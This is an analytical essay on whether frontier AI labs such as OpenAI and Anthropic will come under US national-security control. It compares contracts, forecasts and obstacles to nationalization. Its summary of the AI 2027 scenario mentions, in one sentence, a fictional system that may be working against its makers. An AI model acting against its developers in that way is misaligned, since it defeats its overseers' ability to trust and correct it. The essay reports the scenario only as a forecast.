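# Whether frontier AI labs will merge with national security states, and who would control the result

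## What would count as a merger of an AI lab and the state

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Training such a model takes a large amount of compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run, copy or alter the model, so a thief, a rival or a government would want the weights above all.

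States want these models for several kinds of work. A model that reads software well can find flaws for defenders to repair or attackers to exploit. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Intelligence agencies also collect more material than their analysts can read, and Anthropic says its Claude models sort large volumes of data on classified networks through the software company Palantir. A third use is military planning, which Anthropic listed in 2026 among the tasks that a sudden loss of its models might disrupt.

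Forecasters disagree about where this demand leads. In one outcome, the labs become powers of their own, deciding who may use tools that armies and spy agencies need, and officials have to bargain for access. Anthropic exercised this kind of control on a small scale in 2026, when it kept Mythos from the general public and, as The Cairo Review recounts, chose which technology companies and software maintainers could use it. In the other outcome, the state absorbs the labs through a single government project, a set of defence partnerships, or steady pressure on companies that remain nominally private. Almost any dealing between a lab and an army can look like absorption to one observer and ordinary trade to another, so comparing the two outcomes requires first defining absorption.

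### Decision rights, whoever owns the shares

A lab and the state have merged when the state holds lasting decision rights over the lab's core choices and the lab cannot refuse and carry on as before. Here "the state" means the national security state, which consists of the military, the intelligence agencies and the executive offices that direct them. Shareholding alone does not show whether a merger has happened, because a government could own a tenth of a lab and have no say in what it trains, or own none of it and still decide, through permits and contracts, which models it may release.

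American law already treats control this way when officials review foreign investment in US firms. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company. That power can come from a majority of the shares, but also from board seats, a special share, a contract or "other means."

The same rule counts a power "whether or not exercised". That makes sense for a foreign investor but much less sense for a government, because every government has reserve powers over every company on its territory. If unused powers counted, the whole economy would already have merged with the state. The definition of merger therefore also requires that the state's rights cover this particular lab's core choices, that they last, and that the lab cannot escape them.

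An essay in the Cairo Review similarly argues, from a policy perspective, that the word "nationalization" hides as much as it explains, because formal seizure is only the extreme end of a long continuum. In the essay's view, what matters is who holds the models, who has authority to release them, who controls access and who has the final say.

### Six questions and an exit test

"Decision rights" is still too vague to check against a real case. Six questions make it concrete.

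1. Who owns the firm? Shares usually bring votes. A golden share, a small or special holding with a veto attached, can carry more control than a large ordinary stake.
2. Who holds the weights? A lab that keeps them to itself can cut a customer off. A state with its own copy on its own machines can go on running the model after a quarrel, at least until the model goes out of date.
3. Who has release authority, the power to decide whether and to whom a model becomes available?
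4. Who sets the permitted uses? Labs publish usage policies that forbid some things the law allows. A government may want the right to do anything lawful.
5. Who allocates compute? Training the next model and serving today's customers draw on the same chips, and whoever assigns the chips decides what gets built and who gets served.
6. Who clears or appoints key staff? A security clearance gives the state a veto over who works on secret projects. The power to choose a chief executive goes a great deal further.

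Of the six questions, ownership attracts the most attention, but it is probably the least informative unless the state holds a majority. A majority owner can change the answers to the other five, but a minority stake by itself is little evidence about any of them. No fixed number of answers pointing to state control makes a merger. Lasting state control of model releases, or of the compute for training, would be enough if the lab could not refuse it, but security clearances for the staff of a secret project would not.

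A lab passes the exit test if it can refuse a request from officials and carry on operating. The request might be for a use the lab has ruled out, a delay or a copy of the weights. Losing the contract does not count as failing, because any seller who turns down an order loses the sale. The lab fails if refusing means losing something it needs for the rest of its business, such as its chips, its cloud host, its permission to release models or its other customers.

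A lab's ability to refuse the state is tested only when the two disagree. We would expect a friendly relationship between a lab and the Pentagon whether the lab were entirely free or had no freedom left. One open refusal is therefore better evidence about the lab's independence than a long run of partnership announcements.

### The Pentagon agreements of 2025

In ordinary defence contracting, the buyer specifies a product and firms bid if they accept the terms. The Pentagon's mid-2025 agreements with four frontier labs bound the two sides even less tightly.

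OpenAI (2025) announced the first award on 16 June, for a pilot programme worth up to $200 million with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the US military. On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with the same limit. The stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows", systems that carry out a chain of steps with little human prompting, for warfighting, intelligence and office work.

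The Pentagon's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were prototype "other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as binding agreements that pay for research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern a traditional contract. The Pentagon was buying experiments and did not have to know in advance what finished product it wanted.

It also committed very little money at the start. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the government had obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of award. HigherGov, a service that collects procurement records, shows the total still at about $2 million, or one per cent of the headline figure, at the end of March 2026, with the end date pushed back from June 2026 to June 2027. That record covers only one of OpenAI's agreements with the government. HigherGov also lists, for example, a $3.5 million deal from October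 2025 under which OpenAI provides AI training to US Cyber Command. But sums of this size are too small to give the government control of a frontier lab.

Under the agreements, the answer to nearly all six questions is "the lab". Neither CDAO's notice nor the announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic mention any transfer of shares, weights or release authority. OpenAI set limits on what the military could do with its products: "All use cases must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines." Anthropic presented its strict usage policies as a reason to buy. It also planned to fine-tune (train further) prototypes on defence data, which would adapt some versions of its models to military work without changing the models it sold to everyone else. CDAO wrote of obtaining compute as a customer would, by using the whole government's buying power.

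Google Cloud (2025) said in December that more than 3 million civilian and military Pentagon staff would get the same AI that businesses use. This wide use gives the Pentagon no say over what Google trains or releases. If anything, an army that comes to rely on a commercial product gives the seller some leverage.

The 2025 agreements do not show how the exit test would have turned out, because the Pentagon accepted the labs' written limits at the time. Anthropic at least believed it could leave. When it refused in 2026 to give up two of its limits on military use, it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

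### Lockheed Martin, the dependent contractor

A company can have private shareholders and still get most of its revenue from the state. In August 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the arms maker Lockheed Martin was "basically an arm of the US government" and got 97% of its revenue from federal contracts. Bloomberg's *Lutnick Sparks Rally in Defense Stocks After Ownership Comment* (2025) corrected the number to 73% for 2024. Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, gives 72% for 2025, including 63% of all sales to the Pentagon. Lockheed's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, and in mid-2025 investors unaffiliated with the company held about $106.5 billion worth.

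The government's terms for Lockheed Martin are demanding. According to the company, the government can end a contract for its own convenience, though it generally pays the costs so far plus a profit on them. It has rights in inventions that the company makes with public money and may let competitors use them. Lockheed sometimes starts work before the two sides have agreed on the price and specifications. The government can then set the terms alone, as it has done before, and Lockheed must meet them unless it wins an appeal. Secrecy and export rules limit what the company may disclose and where it may sell, and many of its staff need security clearances.

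Lockheed is close to the line between contracting and merger, but still on the contracting side. It can decline to bid for a particular aircraft, but it could not stop selling to the US government altogether and carry on as before, because it would lose nearly three quarters of its sales. On a broad reading, it therefore fails the exit test. However, the state's decision rights mostly cover the products it pays for, and Lockheed still chooses which programmes to compete for, which companies to buy and what research to fund with its own money.

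| Question | Labs under the 2025 agreements | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the firm? | Private investors | Private investors |
| Who holds the key asset? | The lab holds the weights, sometimes on a cloud company's servers | The company holds the designs; the state has rights in work it paid for |
| Who has release authority? | The lab | The state, for exports and secret work |
| Who sets permitted uses? | The lab, through its usage policy | The buyer |
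| Who allocates compute, or factory capacity? | The lab | The company, within its contracts |
| Who clears or appoints key staff? | The lab appoints | The company appoints; the state clears staff for secret work |
| Could it refuse and carry on? | Apparently, though nobody had tried | One order, yes; the customer as a whole, no |

The Cairo Review expects the labs to end up in something like Lockheed's position, with private owners, secret work, cleared staff and government priority in a crisis. I think the analogy understates what would change. A fighter aircraft has only a handful of lawful buyers, and nobody expects its maker to control how the air force uses it. A frontier model serves an army, a hospital and a schoolchild from the same weights. Terms that affect only the military product at Lockheed could affect everything a lab does.

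### Detachment 201

Who clears or appoints key staff became a public question when the US Army began to commission technology executives as officers. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) described a new reserve unit that would "fuse cutting-edge tech expertise with military innovation". The unit's first four members joined as lieutenant colonels in June 2025: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research lead who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

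They serve as part-time advisers and keep their civilian careers. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), they have advised on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defence against drones. In the same release, the Army announced three more officers: one from the internet company Cloudflare, one from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and one formerly at Reddit. None of the three came from a frontier lab, and by then the Army listed Weil as a former OpenAI executive.

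Critics worried mainly about conflicts of interest, since some of these officers have a financial stake in companies that sell to the military. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports the Army's response that members must disclose their finances and recuse themselves from anything that affects their financial interests, that lawyers review each task, and that the law bars members from choosing vendors. These rules guard against companies gaining influence over the Army. A merger would require the state to gain influence over the labs, and Detachment 201 gives it very little. The Army gained a claim on the time of a few individuals, whom its chief technology officer called deployable, but no seat on a lab's board and no veto over a lab's appointments. Shared loyalties and friendships may still matter, but they don't give the Army decision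 rights over a lab.

### From contracting to hard nationalization

Contracting, regulation, soft nationalization and hard nationalization form a rough scale, ordered by how much the lab can still refuse. Under a contract, the state bargains and pays, and the lab may decline. Under regulation, the state sets general rules that bind every firm, and the lab keeps the choices those rules leave open. In soft nationalization, the state gradually gains control through rules, contracts, access and pressure, while the lab stays privately owned. In hard nationalization, the state takes ownership or runs the lab directly. Merger begins somewhere within soft nationalization, when the lab starts to fail the exit test.

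The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalization of the American labs is already under way, and divides the process into stages. Governments first demand visibility through reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large compute clusters. They then make permission conditional, giving officials a say over risky deployments and the release of weights. Next comes operational integration, which includes secret development streams, state direction of capacity, and priority access to chips and power. Seizure is a last resort. The order is plausible, but calling the early stages soft nationalization is premature. Banks and drug makers also report a great deal to governments, and few people would say that the state has nationalized them, even softly.

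Drug makers are a harder case to classify, because a medicines regulator must approve every new drug before its release. This is still regulation because the regulator applies a published standard to all companies, courts can hear appeals, and the regulator does not want the drug for its own use. A licensing system for AI models could work the same way. If officials could instead hold back one company's model without giving reasons, while their own agencies kept using it, the arrangement would be much closer to a merger.

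Voluntary schemes are hard to classify. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to new models, though no rule requires it. Contracts can be similarly ambiguous, because a lab may be legally free to decline one but not dare to if it needs the same government's help with chips, electricity and building permits.

Anthropic runs the Claude models it built for national security customers on Amazon Web Services, so Amazon is part of the answer to who holds the weights and who allocates the compute. The Cairo Review suggests that labs, cloud providers and governments may come to share control over releases. An official who wanted to stop a model might then be able to go to the cloud provider instead of the lab. Because a lab's freedom to refuse means little if its cloud provider cannot also refuse, the exit test has to cover both companies.

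## Forecasts that labs will be drawn into a government project

Since 2024, several writers have described how American labs could come under state control. Most begin with private companies building something of great military value and the government deciding it cannot leave the decisions to them. They disagree about how quickly officials will act, and about whether the government will create one large project or gradually tighten its control over separate companies.

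### A single project after a shock

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a single government project. In *The Project*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by about 2030.

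In his forecast, models keep improving in large jumps, and by 2025 or 2026 they beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. Scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration occurs along the way, perhaps a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs may add to the alarm. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need a new Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The project starts between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power.

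Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between the labs, the large cloud companies and the government, perhaps built on defence contracts, and he compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not expect the researchers to become military employees, though he allows that they might. He writes that the labs would agree to merge "voluntarily", using the quotation marks himself. The Lockheed comparison is milder than the rest of his description, in which researchers would work under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave, on a national effort that uses every available chip. A lab in that position could not refuse and continue its work, so the project would be a merger even if no shares changed hands.

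Aschenbrenner supports the forecast with two occasions when the US government was late and then moved suddenly. In early 2020 American officials went from playing down Covid to shutting the country within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein's warning reached the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and full-scale work began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner picked both examples because the government did act in the end, so they don't show how often it fails to respond this way to a danger that experts can see coming.

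Aschenbrenner says he is predicting the project, not recommending it, but much of the chapter argues that the country needs it. He writes that start-ups cannot protect their model weights from Chinese intelligence, that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon, and that labs in commercial competition are tempted to skimp on safety. These arguments support a prediction only if officials come to accept them in time, which he largely takes for granted. His timetable also depends on very fast technical progress, and Kannegieter (2024), an early critic, thought the assumptions behind that needed much more scrutiny. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, pointed out that he invests in AI and listed his warning that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Outsiders cannot easily check that prediction, because neither China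 nor the labs would have much reason to disclose a theft.

Five months later the idea had official backing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked for the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system for deciding which defence orders American suppliers must fill first.

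The commission could only give advice, and it set no date. Its argument rests on rivalry with China. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the report found the two countries "neck and neck", with the lead varying from one technology to another. That finding covers emerging technologies in general and does not establish that China was level with the US in the pursuit of AGI. The proposed measures are also much weaker than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. Contracts and priority ratings would give the state some influence over who gets chips first, but they would not settle who holds the weights, decides on releases or runs the labs. Under such a programme, the labs might remain contractors, with the government paying them very well.

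Later works took up the idea. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites Aschenbrenner and the commission as signs of growing interest, and reports on a year of work on how to set up and secure a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also cites the commission. It examines a single project under direct government control, which it places at the extreme end of a spectrum, and suggests that the Defense Production Act (DPA) might supply the legal authority. Both works help explain how such a project might run, but they are weak evidence that one is coming because they draw on the same few calls for it.

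### Control one step at a time

In August 2024, AI governance researchers Cheng and Katzke responded to Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Soft Nationalization*. They accept most of his premises, including that private American labs lead the field, that advanced AI will matter for cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, and that Washington treats technological superiority over its rivals as a top priority. They therefore expect officials to seek more control as the technology improves, but to gain it piece by piece.

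Cheng and Katzke think a single consolidated project is unlikely, partly because officials would worry about losing the American lead by ending competition between the labs. American policy has also leaned towards private provision since the 1980s. Several frontier labs belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars that have built their long-term plans around AI, so a takeover would hurt shareholders and meet fierce resistance in the courts and Congress. Cheng and Katzke's most important reason is that the government probably doesn't need to own the labs, because it can get secure weights, military access and a say over dangerous uses separately.

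They list thirteen sets of policy levers, most of which run from mild to severe. Oversight might range from collecting data on a lab's operations to stationing officials there permanently. The government might advise a lab's management or, at the other extreme, appoint its executives. It could require reports on compute or own the largest clusters. Control over staff could range from security clearances to conscription. The government could also take a small stake in a lab, a golden share or full ownership. The other levers cover joint projects, training runs, customers, permitted uses, research secrecy, cybersecurity, the containment of risky models, and taxes and profits.

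The forecast is easy to satisfy because the list is so broad that it includes one-off contracts, which leave a lab as free as before. The forecast is informative about a merger only if it specifies which levers the government will use and how far it will go. Cheng and Katzke give three hypothetical cases, which they do not present as likely. In the first, set in 2027, foreign governments lure away leading researchers, and the US government restricts where such people may work and travel. In the second, set in 2029, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous drones, and the US government puts its own representatives on lab boards and requires permits for the best chips. In the third, set in 2035, a biotechnology start-up finds a way to design targeted viruses, and the US government buys it outright. The start-up, which is not a frontier lab, is the only company completely nationalized in the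 three cases.

Aschenbrenner and his two critics disagree mostly about how frightened officials will become. If Washington sees AI as an important industry, share prices and lawsuits are major obstacles to a government project. But a president who believed that superintelligence was a year away, and would determine which country dominated the world, would probably look for a way around them.

The Cairo Review essay, which draws on nearly two more years of events, describes a process that runs from visibility through conditional permission to operational integration. Its evidence of visibility is President Biden's 2023 order, which used the DPA to make developers report safety tests and large compute clusters, and the labs' cooperation with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the process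 can go backwards.

According to the essay, conditional permission was first tested in mid-2026, when the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model over concerns that users could bypass its safeguards. Operational integration has also begun on a small scale, with Anthropic placing engineers inside the National Security Agency.

Four kinds of event could push the US government into operational integration or beyond it. A model might cross a recognized threshold of danger, especially if its developer admitted that it was unsafe to release generally. The essay treats Anthropic's Mythos as an early case of this. The government might lose track of what the labs are doing, for instance by learning too late about a major training run. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access and the right to override the vendor. Finally, there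 might be a foreign shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival had tied its best models to its military.

These triggers are so broad that almost any serious AI incident would fit at least one, which makes the forecast hard to disprove. Military dependence is probably the easiest to test, because officials would have to write a right of override into a contract or an order. The essay gives no precise date but predicts that the pressures will converge in the late 2020s. It also predicts that Washington will avoid a direct takeover as long as it can, because one would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the Constitution that nobody could settle quickly.

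### The Oversight Committee in AI 2027

A gradual process can still be fast. In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), the government gains a share in running the leading lab within a year. Kokotajlo is another former OpenAI researcher, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their fictional lab, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its research, so each model helps build the next.

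The Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, though its own procurement rules slow it down. In February 2027 the company shows officials a new model, Agent-2, which is nearly as good at hacking as the best humans and can run as thousands of copies. Someone in the cabinet suggests nationalization, but the president's advisers warn that it would ruin a successful industry, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. China then steals the model's weights, and the White House places military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. By May the contract requires everyone who works on the models to have a security clearance. Some foreigners are taken off the work, as are some employees who are considered suspect because of their politics or their sympathy with AI safety.

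By August, OpenBrain's systems are doing most of its research, and the White House is wiretapping employees to catch spies. The White House also prepares a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The story later splits into two endings, and the state consolidates compute in the one where development slows down.

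In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers, and the public is furious. The White House fears both the AI itself and that a private company has become too powerful. It expands its contract with OpenBrain again to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but drop the idea after intense protests from staff.

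The security rules, clearances and joint committee in this sequence all appear in Cheng and Katzke's list. Together they probably amount to a merger, without the government having to buy the company, because OpenBrain cannot refuse a White House order and continue as before. The protests over the chief executive suggest that the company keeps some bargaining power, and it is unclear from the story up to the split which side dominates the committee.

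The scenario's speed depends on AI taking over AI research. If that automation were slower, officials would have more time, and some of the fear that drives the story might never arise. The authors think their account through the end of 2026 is much better grounded than what follows. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In July 2025, they added a year and a half to their median estimate of when an AI could outperform the best human coders.

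### Nationalization after a market failure

The forecasts above all start from the idea that AI looks too powerful to leave in private hands. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to take over the two companies if they fail financially. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. The leading products are similar enough to keep prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly behind them. The companies could collapse if investors decide that they cannot earn a growing return.

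They would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would own the computing side and run it like a water or electricity utility, under strict price rules. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and executives and investors would get no generous payout.

This is a proposal, and Schneier and Sanders say they do not know when the condition for it might arise. It is the clearest case of hard nationalization among these scenarios, though it might not be a merger with the national security state. Schneier and Sanders want open models that serve the public, and they would drop the pursuit of AGI. A later administration could still turn such laboratories to military work, and some existing national laboratories already design nuclear weapons.

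### How the forecasts have fared

Some of these predictions can now be checked against events. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models and giving officials early access to them. It also reports that senior officials had discussed taking equity stakes in AI companies, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested giving the government shares. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that frontier developers already work with CAISI on pre-release tests.

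| Forecast or proposal | Expected for 2025 or 2026 | Position by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Washington grows alarmed and debates a Manhattan Project for AGI (2026 or 2027) | Partly: Mythos caused alarm and a draft Senate bill mentioned "potential nationalization", but the president chose voluntary testing |
| Situational Awareness | The labs merge and the project begins (late 2026 at the earliest) | No; OpenAI and Anthropic had filed for separate stock-market listings. The forecast runs to 2028 |
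| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Congress funds an AGI programme (advice, no date) | No such programme |
| Cheng and Katzke | Control grows lever by lever, without consolidation | Broadly yes, though the main new federal scheme was voluntary |
| *AI 2027* | China begins to nationalize its AI research (mid-2026) | No; The Cairo Review describes private labs under state steering |
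| *AI 2027* | The Pentagon expands direct contracts, slowly (late 2026) | Contracts began early, in mid-2025, and little money had moved on OpenAI's pilot award |
| The Cairo Review | Escalation continues through the late 2020s | Too early to score; the essay dates from June 2026 |
| Schneier and Sanders | The labs fail in the markets and the state takes them over (no date) | The condition had not arisen |

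The gradual forecasts did best, but they were also easier to get right, because small government steps are common. The Cairo Review essay deserves little credit for fitting the events of early 2026, because it appeared after they had happened. Aschenbrenner was right that cooperation might be "voluntary" in a doubtful sense, given reports that AI executives feel they must offer early access, but offering early access is still far from merging the labs.

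Some of what *AI 2027* described happened earlier than it predicted. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, keeps its most capable model from the public in January 2027, and Anthropic did the same with Mythos in 2026. But OpenBrain works hard to stay on good terms with the executive branch, while the sharpest real conflict of early 2026 began when Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use. None of the forecasts from 2024 and 2025 centered on such a dispute. They paid much more attention to theft, secrecy and Chinese competition than to who decides which uses are permitted.

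### Coherence and probability

A scenario can show that a path to state control is coherent, with each step giving someone a reason to take the next. *AI 2027* does this for a government that gains a share in managing a lab through a contract, without buying the lab or passing a new law. Describing closely how a policy might work in practice can also expose its weak points, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues call this kind of test "scenario scrutiny". In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed one example, a later scenario about openness between the United States and China.

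None of this shows how likely the path is. As an illustration, if a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable, because each new detail could turn out differently.

A merger is also more likely than any single scenario that leads to one, since both a sudden shock and a slow accumulation of rules could end in state control. Scenarios don't provide the combined probability, which requires explicit estimates such as those that participants gave for several kinds of government-led project in *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*.

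## Reasons to expect the labs to stay separate, and published probabilities

Any such estimate has to allow for the obstacles to a merger. Buying the labs would be very expensive, their best researchers could leave, and no company keeps the lead for long. The labs also have foreign customers and investors, rivals that give their models away, and political defenders. These problems are serious for a government that wants to own a lab, but less so if it only wants to decide what the lab does.

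### What the labs would cost

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round, and Anthropic at $965 billion in its May round, according to The Paypers (2026). Buying both at those valuations would have cost about $1.8 trillion, or nearly two years of the US defence budget, which is roughly $1 trillion a year.

By late November, buying Anthropic would have cost a government much more. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed that day at $97.17, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at about $1.75 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion for existing shares and $1.8 trillion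 fully diluted, which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive. A government buying the whole company would have to pay for those shares too.

OpenAI's latest round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Buying both companies would therefore cost about $3 trillion, or three years of the defence budget, before any takeover premium. A bare majority of the shares would cost $1.5 trillion. These figures exclude xAI, which is part of SpaceX (worth about $1.95 trillion in November), and Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet.

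The comparison with the defence budget makes a purchase look harder than it is in one respect, because a government that buys shares at a fair price owns something worth that price. It loses only the value that disappears under state ownership, though that could be most of it. OpenAI reportedly told investors that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year. Its price of $1.25 trillion is 25 times that revenue and rests mainly on growth that has not happened yet. If state ownership cut the multiple to five, the government would have paid $1.25 trillion for a company worth $250 billion.

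A lab's price can also fall before anyone buys it. In early October, prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion, and a month later they were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written by a former technical employee of a frontier lab under the name jhallard, argues that a public fight with the executive branch would lower a lab's valuation, make it harder to raise money and put its huge compute contracts in doubt. The government could then guarantee those contracts in return for board seats.

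More importantly, as Cheng and Katzke argued, control doesn't require a purchase. A golden share costs very little, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax that AI companies would pay in stock. Pressuring suppliers costs even less. In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that most of Anthropic's compute sits in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that at least Amazon and Microsoft have military contracts. Without those suppliers Anthropic could not have stayed a frontier lab. Anthropic described its situation differently, but even on the harshest reading the threat would have cost the Treasury almost nothing. High valuations are therefore hardly evidence against soft nationalization, though they are good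 evidence against hard nationalization unless the markets collapse or the law lets the government pay less than the market price.

### Researchers who can leave

A frontier lab might stop working if key staff resigned, whereas a steel mill keeps working without its managers. According to jhallard, a handful of researchers make the difference between a leading lab and a middling one, and much of what they know is not written down. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so they can join a rival at once. Many of them are already rich and care more about the mission than about additional money. Meta offered researchers from other labs pay worth tens of millions of dollars but, according to jhallard, still had not caught up.

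jhallard imagines the government compelling Anthropic to remove refusals that it has trained into a model. Work slows first, as people stop staying late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably beginning with alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Managers have to reorganise their teams, so unrelated projects slip. Investors and customers notice. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

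We cannot infer from this thought experiment how many people would actually leave. That also depends on whether they have somewhere to go. If the US government pressured only one lab, the others would happily hire its staff, but if it imposed the same terms on every American lab, a researcher who quit would have to leave the country or the field. Officials also have leverage over anyone who needs a visa or a security clearance.

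Employees' strong convictions do not always favour independence. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are now too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. People with those views might welcome a government veto over releases, even if they would resign over autonomous weapons.

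The best reply to the staff objection comes from jhallard's own essay. Every lab is trying to automate its research, and success would weaken the employees' bargaining position. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one run by 15 executives with largely automated research looks like a defence contractor, which officials have decades of experience dealing with. jhallard thinks the most likely long-run outcome may be that the government waits. On that view, the staff objection is a much stronger argument against a merger in 2026 than against one in 2030.

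### Several labs, foreign money and open weights

The leading labs overtake one another on benchmark rankings within weeks, so if a government seized the best one, another might soon surpass it. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) argues more broadly that forecasts placing AGI inside one company with a few decision-makers are misleading, even if progress is fast.

That counts heavily against Aschenbrenner's single project but less against a merger, because the state could set the same terms for four labs as for one. Competition might even help bring about a merger, since an official turned down by one lab can offer the contract to another. In one of jhallard's possible outcomes, several labs compete to be the most convenient government partner.

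Foreign business gives the labs a reason to stay separate from national security states. The Japanese group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX both joined OpenAI's November round, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026) reports that OpenAI also signed a multi-year agreement with the Emirati energy company ADNOC and the technology group G42, with plans for AI agents to help run ADNOC's production, refining and trading. A foreign oil company would have good reason to worry if the Pentagon could direct the supplier of those agents, and OpenAI could lose many such customers if it visibly merged with the state.

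Foreign customers probably make an open government takeover of a lab less attractive and quiet control easier. Foreign sales can coexist with heavy state control, as they do for arms makers, which sell abroad with their government's approval. The US government also restricts exports of advanced chips, so a lab that wants to expand overseas needs the government's goodwill.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the motive for a merger. An agency can run one on its own machines without accepting a vendor's limits, and it gains less from controlling a lab if free models are nearly as good. jhallard suggests that a model obtained by compulsion might, within a year, fall behind what a capable hobbyist could run at home. That would not matter for many military jobs, where reliability counts for more. But a small advantage can be decisive in cyberwarfare, so officials would still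 want the newest closed models for that. How much open models weaken the motive therefore depends on how far they trail closed ones. The closest figure jhallard gives is a lead of about seven months for American labs over Chinese ones in early 2026.

### Political resistance

Many American politicians and policy groups dislike state control on principle. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even public ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety, security and jobs. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects even to milder rules. He called a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture" because large labs could afford the costs and start-ups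 could not. Anthropic's share sale has also given more investors a reason to oppose a takeover.

There is also pressure to nationalize the labs. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues from the left that oligarchs should not hold something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned other technology leaders that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs.

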